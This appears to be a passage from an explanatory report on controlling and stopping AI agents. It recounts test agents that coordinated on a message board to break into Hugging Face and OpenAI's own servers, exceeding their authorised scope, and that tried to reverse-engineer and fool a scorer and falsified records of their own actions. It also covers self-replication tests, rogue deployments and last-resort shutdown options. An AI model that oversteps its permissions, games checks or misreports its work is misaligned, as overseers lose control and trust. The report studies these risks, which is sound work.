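Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents after testing resumed. About 1,200 of them used the new message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

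Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

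The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many agents continued the attack for days after they had the right flag, and this did not improve their scores. An operator predicting their behaviour from the real scoring rules would have had no reason to expect this.

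Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July and were running their own commands there that afternoon. By the end of the intrusion on 13 July, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took passwords and other credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private collections of source code. They also took over a test application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service, and used an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name.

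In the transcripts, agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One noted that it had authority to attack only its assigned target, which did not include Hugging Face. Early press coverage was more charitable about what the agents understood. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support the employee's view better than the suggestion that the models didn't see their work as cheating.

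These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack soon joined the attack. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real systems without permission. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on shared tasks, and believes this training carried over to agents working on separate tasks.

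A few agents declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues describe one clear case, in which an agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out. OpenAI quotes several others that called the attack unethical or refused to help. Neither source gives a total. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner to ask for access, and the agent that proposed it complied. So the models had learned some limits, but these were too weak to stop the group.

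None of the agents alerted a person. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so, and in some of these the agent wrote that reporting was not its task or that it had nobody to tell. Operators might get earlier warnings if they gave agents an easy way to report problems, but some agents treated the board as the proper authority and might turn to it instead.

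### Who stopped the agents

Hugging Face ended the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On 13 July it cancelled the credentials the agents were using and asked Modal to remove the agents from the application they had taken over. The attack had already weakened by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably shut them down, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. Nobody seems to have done this to stop the attack, so luck may have helped Hugging Face.

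Agents were still loose in OpenAI's own systems, and between 13 and 19 July they gained administrator access to a cluster of research computers. The alert of 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. That would be a quick response to a human intruder, but in those five and a half hours agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

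The alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected the agents to that attack on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done elsewhere.

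Stopping the tests and then the model took OpenAI ten days, even though it owned the computers and the agents do not seem to have copied the model anywhere else. On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym entirely, closed 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down every job using the research model's family and locked away the weights. It halted all remaining training and use of the model and its derivatives on 25 July. Four days later, staff found another version from the same family still running and shut it down.

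On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Containing a group of agents therefore requires more than halting each one, because later agents may find their notes and tools and continue their work.

### Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Anthropic's disclosure came on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), two Claude models and an internal model had broken into three organisations during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. One of the models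 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Those tests dated back to April, so the public learned of the earliest problems more than three months after they happened. Anthropic itself may have noticed sooner. The UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice that its own agents had acted against outsiders that summer.

METR has collected a longer list of 44 incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In these incidents, large AI companies' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results. The incidents vary greatly in seriousness. An agent that fakes a test result hasn't escaped, but the fake result may lead its operators to trust it with more access.

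### A warning or a badly run test

Some observers see the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that containment is failing. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies, with their current systems, can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside test environments. Researchers it cites say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last one people get. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot.

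The speed of the second escape supports this view. OpenAI had tested its sandbox beforehand, but the agents got out through unknown flaws. After engineers fixed the weaknesses they had discovered, the agents found others within days. Wijk and colleagues also doubt that a single agent could have managed some of what the agents did together. Some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Security teams may therefore underestimate what a thousand agents can do if they base their estimates on one.

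Other observers blame the way OpenAI ran the test. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and governance, and to warning signs the company missed. OpenAI's own account gives this criticism plenty of support. The company had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

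That estimate is plausible, since the agents described their plans openly. But it answers only part of the criticism, because OpenAI received a relevant alert two weeks before the intrusion and decided not to act on it. Another alert on 9 or 10 July would have helped only if the people receiving it had decided differently. OpenAI has since changed its rules on when people who receive alerts must stop a run.

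OpenAI also tested how much its normal product set-up would have helped. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym tasks, running the models with the instructions and supporting software used in OpenAI's products could cut their tendency to compromise systems without permission more than a hundredfold. A separate AI reviewer, which checks risky actions before an agent carries them out, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

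A hundredfold reduction makes the incident a poor guide to how often ordinary customers' agents would behave this way. If the reduction had applied evenly, about 7 agents would have joined the attack instead of 700, and the message board might never have got going. But the damage would not necessarily have been a hundred times smaller, because a single agent found the first way into Hugging Face's servers and shared it, and hundreds of others followed. If that agent had been one of the seven, Hugging Face would still have had an intruder.

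To learn how dangerous a model could be, a company has to test it without the filters that make it refuse requests, because a thief who stole the weights could remove them too. During such a test, the company can still monitor the model's reasoning, limit its connections and keep someone ready to stop the run. OpenAI chose a test that required weaker safeguards on the model but didn't strengthen the safeguards around it to compensate.

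The two interpretations are closer than they sound. Containment includes the people who set up a test and respond to its alarms, so bad management can make it fail just as a software flaw can. Anthropic also set up its tests incorrectly. Both companies probably made mistakes because this kind of work is harder to do properly than it looks, not because they were unusually careless. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents at a time will make some mistakes in its settings, so its barriers need to hold despite them, especially if the agents are looking for mistakes.

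Still, the case does not show that such agents are impossible to contain. Some tasks required software packages, so the agents had a connection to a shared service that could reach the internet. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research sandboxes, at least at first. Nothing in its report suggests that an agent could have got out of a computer with no connections. But such a computer is no use for many of the jobs companies want agents to do, so companies will keep opening connections and will have to defend each one.

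### Unknown rates and missing evidence

The facts of the Hugging Face case fit several very different failure rates. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. They were about 58% of the agents that used the message board, and more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the main phase joined the attack. The agents were copying one another, so their decisions were not 700 independent pieces of evidence. In measuring how often a test leads to a break-in, the whole attack counts as one failure, and OpenAI has not published how many comparable tests ended without a break-in.

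METR's list of 44 incidents has the same problem, because nobody knows how many agent runs it should be compared with. A longer list next year could mean that agents had become less controllable, that companies were running more of them, or that companies were looking harder for incidents.

Incidents also become known only if somebody notices them. The agents at OpenAI were easy to notice because they caused an outage, sent tens of thousands of messages and broke into a company with its own security staff. A single agent that quietly copied a file from a less careful victim might have left no sign that anyone would recognise. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their cases soon after OpenAI did, possibly because they had gone back through old records to look for them. If so, companies that haven't looked may have undiscovered cases.

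The agents also falsified records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The known examples were small, obvious tests aimed at deceiving the automated scorer. There was little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people, but the investigators say they might have missed subtler changes. This is a problem for anyone who uses such records to monitor agents, because an agent that can alter them to deceive a scorer can also alter them for other purposes.

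Outsiders depend on the developer for nearly everything else. On their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then provided a much fuller set, and the investigators discovered the false records only on their third visit. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and it withheld some details of how it had trained the model. The investigators say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

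Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the questions that matter most to the dispute about management, which concern the safeguards, the company's response and its plans to prevent a repeat. The public therefore has only OpenAI's word on these. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, but they could not have covered so much material in six days without it.

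Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the agents' exact prompt. Wijk and colleagues write that the instructions clearly told agents to use only the intended flaw, so simple confusion about the task is unlikely to explain the attack. Clearer instructions prevented most shutdown resistance in experiments, but without the full prompt, other researchers can't test whether a clear ban on touching outside systems would have prevented this attack.

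Platformer points out that OpenAI did not have to publish any of this detail. Companies that disclose more will appear to have worse records than those that disclose less, so companies have a reason to keep quiet. Investigators with legal powers could reduce that problem. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the attack, and other states asked the company to preserve its documents.

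## What it takes to stop a system already in use

OpenAI needed ten days to stop all the agents it was running in July, even though it owned the computers they ran on. In ordinary business use, the parts of an agent often belong to different companies. An accounts department might rent an agent from a software firm, which pays an AI developer for a model that runs on a cloud company's machines. Each company can switch off its own part, but other parts may keep running.

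### Six places to stop an agent

| Level | Who can act | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Process (the running program) | The user, or the company running the agent | Jobs it has started on other computers, and other agents |
| Credentials (passwords and digital keys) | The services that accept them | The agent, and any accounts it has created |
| Customer account | The AI developer or cloud company | The same model for every other customer |
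| Hosted service | The developer, or a cloud company offering the model | Copies elsewhere, and agents that can switch to another model |
| Data centre | Its operator, the power supplier or a government | Copies and backups in other data centres |
| Chips | Whoever has physical control of them | Every other chip that can run the model |

Ending the process is usually the quickest step, but only someone with access to the machine can do it. Hugging Face couldn't do this to the agents attacking it, so it cancelled their credentials, which shut them out but left them running at OpenAI.

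Switching off the hosted service stops the model for all customers at once, but it may not stop their agents. Some agent software works with models from several companies. If a firm has set its agent to use a second model when the first stops responding, the agent keeps working after a recall, with the second model making the decisions.

The switches lower in the table stop more copies but also harm more bystanders. Cutting the power to a data centre halts everything in the building, which may include a hospital's records system. A government can forbid chip makers to sell more chips to a customer, but the makers can't halt chips they have already sold unless they built in a way to do so.

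For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched the public documentation of 30 widely used agents for stop controls. They found a way to pause or stop the agent for 20 of them. For four others (Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n) they found none, although these agents can act without supervision. On some business platforms, customers can only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A manager with one faulty agent and fifty useful ones might hesitate to do either. Users of two of the browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, can't easily step in until the agent has finished.

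These counts are based on documents, since Staufer and colleagues didn't test the controls. An agent may have a good stop button that isn't documented, and a documented one may be slow or leave some of the agent's work running. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments on their entries.

### A payment already sent

Suppose a company's accounts agent instructs its bank at 10 a.m. to pay £40,000 to someone who turns out to be a fraudster, and a supervisor ends the agent's process five seconds later. The bank still has the instruction and will carry it out. Cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't help, because the bank checked them when the instruction arrived. Somebody has to contact the bank. If the bank sends its payments in a batch at 4 p.m., the company has nearly six hours to withdraw the instruction. If the agent used an instant transfer, the money may have arrived before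 the supervisor acted, and the bank can only ask the recipient's bank to send it back.

Stopping the agent can also cause a duplicate payment. If the agent has sent a payment instruction but not yet recorded it, then after a restart it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again. Programmers usually prevent this by giving each payment a unique reference, so that the bank rejects a second instruction with the same reference. Without one, someone has to compare the agent's records with the bank's before restarting the agent.

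A faster switch would make little difference here. If the agent makes 20 payments a minute and the supervisor notices the problem after 15 minutes, the agent has already made 300 payments. Ending the process takes another five seconds, enough time for one or two more.

### Who has a copy

Whether a developer can recall a model depends mostly on who holds the weights.

| Situation | Can the developer halt every copy? | Who else has to act |
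|---|---|---|
| Served only by the developer | Yes, if it knows all of its own copies | Nobody |
| Embedded in other firms' products | Usually, if the firms rent access and don't hold the weights | Cloud companies that offer the model, and product makers that need a substitute |
| Open-weight | No | Everyone who has a copy |
| Stolen or self-copied | No | Whoever controls the machines, once somebody finds them |

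When only the developer serves a model, customers never receive the weights. They send text to the developer's computers, which calculate each reply. If the developer stops running the model, every customer loses access, including those who would rather keep it. But to stop every copy, the developer needs a complete list of its own copies, which OpenAI lacked in July.

A developer can still cut off a model that runs inside other firms' products, but it may have little idea what will break. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, lets businesses build agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues point out that the company running such a platform can't anticipate every way customers will use it, and that the customers can't inspect the model. OpenAI could withdraw the model without knowing which customers had agents halfway through a job. The business that set up an agent knows what the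 job is, but it can't tell whether the model has a fault that makes stopping urgent.

An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, and the user needs nothing more from the developer. The developer can take down its download page and ask people to delete their copies. But if 10,000 people have a copy and 99% comply, 100 copies remain, and any of their owners can put the model back online. UK AISI notes that developers also can't patch weaknesses in weights they no longer host, and that users can cheaply remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests.

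A stolen model is harder to find than an open-weight one, since the thief has reason to hide it. But there may be only one or two copies, and the thief may not want to share them. If investigators trace the theft quickly, they could recover or destroy every copy, which is unrealistic for a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A model that had copied itself would present the same problem, except that the copy might try to copy itself again.

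### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The clearest recent case of a recall is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the order to the Department of Commerce. Anthropic announced the same day that it would disable both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

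The order covered only foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off all users worldwide.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic disputes that the finding was serious and reports that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The company had an interest in that result, but outsiders can run the same comparison.

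Anthropic trained a new filter that, by the company's own count, blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July. Anthropic restored it first on its own platforms and later on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. At first, only a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

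The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide at very short notice, even when the developer thinks the order is mistaken. It is much weaker evidence about loss of control. The government was worried about what people might do with Fable 5, and nobody reported any attempt by the model to avoid suspension. Anthropic cooperated and kept the weights, so it could bring the model back within a day. Stopping the model would have been harder if the company had refused or had lost track of a copy.

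### Pauses in training

Developers have also paused work on unreleased models. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it held its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past a network restriction during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause, which according to the Press Trust of India covered all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as running them with tools.

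A training pause is about the easiest kind of shutdown because one company owns the computers, no customer loses a service, and engineers can usually resume from a saved copy of the weights. The pauses show that both companies would accept delay in a competitive market. But each company decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, and a pause at one developer does not stop training at another.

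### When people need the system

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after it had been available for only three days. Few customers can have reorganised their work around it by then, and Anthropic's other models remained available. A model that hospitals and banks had used for three years would be harder to withdraw.

A hospital that gets 1,000 scans a day might use an AI system to read the simple ones. Without it, the staff could read only 700 a day. A suspension as long as Fable 5's would leave 5,400 scans unread, and some of those patients would have an urgent condition. The hospital might then ask for an exemption from the order, even though the order was meant to protect it.

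This affects how much evidence people will want before they stop a system. Let $p$ be the probability that the system really is dangerous, $H$ the harm that stopping it would prevent if so, and $D$ the cost of doing without it. Stopping is worthwhile when

$$pH > D \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{D}{H}$$

If stopping a system would cost £1 million and prevent £100 million of harm, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify stopping. If the organisation has come to depend on the system so much that stopping would cost £20 million, it should wait until the probability reaches 20%. This delay results from dependence rather than carelessness, and a system that is getting worse may do a lot of damage while the evidence builds up. Keeping enough staff to do the work by hand lowers the cost of stopping, but it means paying them even in years when nothing goes wrong.

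Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents rely on one of three model families (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini), so withdrawing one of these would interrupt many products that their users see as unrelated. Using several cloud companies offers no protection against an order directed at the model's developer, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), pointed out after the suspension. A second developer's model does help, provided the business has tried it beforehand, and nine of the agents in the index explicitly let customers choose among providers. But a backup model also means that an agent may keep running after a regulator has the first one withdrawn.

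In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that countries competing in AI should make resilience a core part of their strategy as they build agents into economic and technical systems. The usual argument for resilience is that services should survive a failure, but resilience matters just as much for control, because an operator who can do without a system for a month is much freer to switch it off.

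Operators can sometimes disable only the dangerous part of a system, but only if they know which part that is. For example, a bank could withdraw an agent's authority to make payments and still let it answer questions about them.

### Whether a copy could survive on its own

All of these switches depend on somebody being able to find the system. Most of them couldn't reach a model that had copied itself to a computer its developer didn't know about, so UK AISI tests models for the abilities they would need to do this. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial companies require. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the institute's 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60%.

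UK AISI still considered the models unlikely to manage this in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and UK AISI uses simulated payment and cloud services where it can. It also tests the steps separately, while a model copying itself in the real world would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did better at the early steps of getting money and computing power than at installing themselves on the new machine and keeping their access to it.

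A model could score well on the individual steps of self-copying and still nearly always fail to complete the whole sequence. If self-copying took ten independent steps and a model had one try at each, with a 60% chance of success, it would complete all ten about 0.6% of the time. At 95% a step, it would succeed about 60% of the time, so a fairly modest improvement on each step could quickly make overall success much more likely. Repeated attempts would also help. At a 0.6% success rate, about six of a thousand agents trying separately would succeed, unless an early failure alerted someone.

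Those results are more than a year old. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models can now copy themselves without human help, and warns that people with few resources may soon be able to release AI agents that spread in this way. But a copy also has to keep running, and a large model needs expensive chips for as long as it operates. If a copy needed eight of them and a cloud company charged $3 an hour for each, it would cost about $17,000 a month. The copy would have to earn that money, steal it, or use somebody else's machines without permission. People tend to investigate unpaid bills and overloaded servers. Small models avoid much of this difficulty because they can run on an ordinary computer, but they are less capable.

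A self-copying model needn't leave its developer's buildings, where chips are plentiful and the developer pays for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial exercise in which METR assessed this possibility at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The exercise examined the risk of a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

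The July incident fits this assessment quite well, since OpenAI's agents lost their foothold within days of somebody treating their activity as urgent. But METR's conclusion covers only agents inside a company, where investigators can search every machine, and nobody can do that across the whole internet.

### Options of last resort

If copies of an AI system had spread around the world and were causing a catastrophe, governments would have few good choices. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to use on its own at short notice.

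The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Because walls weaken the pulse, data centres might well survive it, but the electricity grid might not. The explosions would also look like the start of an attack to other nuclear powers, which might respond with nuclear weapons of their own. People could lose power and communications while the AI still had both.

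Shutting down the internet would make it harder for copies of an AI to spread and coordinate. But engineers designed the internet to survive the loss of its parts, and Vermeer considers it physically impossible to disconnect all of it in time. The internet has more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Interfering with the systems that direct its traffic might be more practical, but would need the cooperation of organisations in several countries, and a capable AI might get around the disruption. Meanwhile, banks, emergency services and traffic control would suffer. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise the search for every copy, and its deletion, without the internet.

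His third option is to release other AI programs against the rogue AI, either to use up the computing power it needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work, and it would do less damage to everything else, but it is also the most speculative option. A program able to defeat a rogue AI might need just as much independence, and people might then lose control of that program too. It would have one advantage over the rogue AI, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on stolen machines.

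Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential. His conclusion applies to an extreme case, in which an AI has spread or is about to spread worldwide, threatens human survival or the continuity of government, and can function without human maintainers. He deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better wherever people know the target. Most stolen or runaway copies would presumably be targets of this more manageable kind, at least at first.

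The hard part may be identifying what to stop. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible, because that would shape how other countries responded. OpenAI took nine days to recognise its own agents even in the July attack, which was far smaller. In a global crisis, a government might have to ask another country to switch off a data centre before it could prove what was running there. Vermeer recommends arranging such cooperation beforehand, since there would be no time to negotiate it from scratch.

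## What experts and the public believe about controlling AI

Vermeer advises governments to arrange shutdown cooperation before a crisis that may never happen. Whether they do so will depend partly on how likely experts and voters think a loss of control is. Experts disagree widely about this, and most surveys of them cover the risk of human extinction rather than whether people could stop an AI system.

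### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the off switch directly. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded, or about 10%. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements bear on control:

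| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

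Field concludes that experts fall into two camps. Those who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe it can be switched off, expect AIs to have no goals of their own and think people exaggerate the risks. Those who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation to emerge and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

These beliefs are only loosely correlated. Field treated two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many respondents must hold some beliefs from each camp. The three professional groups gave similar answers about self-preservation but very different ones about the off switch, so they seem to disagree more about whether people could switch machines off than about whether machines will try to stay on.

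The word "always" also makes the statement about the off switch hard to agree with. Someone who expected the switch to work 99% of the time should disagree, so the 65% who didn't agree may include people who are fairly confident that AI can be controlled.

Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of other respondents. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety research.

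The numbers are too small to support much of this. If the percentages apply to all 111 respondents, about 26 people knew the term well, and 4 of them trusted the switch. About ten respondents were safety researchers, and their average of 1.29 means hardly any of them trusted it. If all ten knew the term and none trusted the switch, then 4 of the other 16 people who knew the term did, or 25%. The remaining gap between 25% and 41% could easily be chance.

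Even a real gap would not show that reading about safety changes people's minds, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. Field randomly assigned each participant a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or a neutral magazine article, and participants' opinions barely changed. A five-minute reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they saw the arguments.

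### The odds of a fatal loss of control

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run a much larger survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Some estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%.

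These answers are inconsistent. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the narrower question should have produced the lower number. Different people answered the two versions, but naming a cause may also have made the outcome easier to imagine. Press reports confused the two questions. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* gave 5% as the chance that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity, but that figure came from the question that didn't mention control.

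An estimate of extinction through loss of control combines two judgments:

$$P(\text{catastrophe through loss of control}) = P(\text{loss of control}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{loss of control})$$

The survey answers set only a minimum for the chance of losing control of AI, because they estimate the chance that people lose control and that this is catastrophic. A researcher who answers 10% may think there is a 20% chance of losing control and a 50% chance that this would be catastrophic, or may consider loss of control certain but expect a catastrophe only one time in ten. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also noted that an irreversible loss of control over some systems need not be catastrophic. If their answers were consistent, at least half of the people who answered the 2023 question about control thought there was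 a 10% or greater chance of losing it.

AI Impacts published the latest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses (10%). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these after removing responses from people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general question had doubled to 10%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, including the one about control, the average was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers put the risk at 1% or less.

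Researchers also have many concerns about AI besides loss of control. According to Portfolio, 46% were substantially or extremely concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals, compared with 83% about AI helping to spread false information. In another survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. Someone can think there is a 10% chance of a disaster and still worry more about other things.

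Who responds can greatly affect these figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% when researchers asked the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk nearly the same general question. A survey with a 10% response rate could be skewed in either direction. A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that unconcerned researchers had ignored the 2023 questionnaire, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. AI Impacts thinks its sample has too few people from the leading companies, who now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

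Another reason for caution is that the researchers' median forecast on a related question moved 19 years earlier. In 2016, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. By the 2024 survey, that date was 2042.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel in spring 2026 about an AI-caused disaster that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. A high estimate would not necessarily reflect doubts about control, because terrorists could cause such a disaster with an AI that obeyed them perfectly.

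### Reasons given by well-known researchers

Surveys rarely record why respondents chose their numbers, but several prominent researchers explained their views in 2026. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He also thinks early failures are weak evidence that no solution exists. The two views are compatible because people may not find a solution in time.

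Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, told Canada's House of Commons in March that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that he worries most about systems that can take actions as well as answer questions. In September Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", because people have never before created anything that might soon be smarter than they are. He added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, so his evidence does not seem to support a specific figure.

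David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit that works on AI risk, described how people could lose control of AI without it escaping. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), he argued that people are giving AI more and more power as they automate the economy and delegate decisions, even about whom to kill in war. A perfect off switch would not prevent this, because nobody would be willing to use it.

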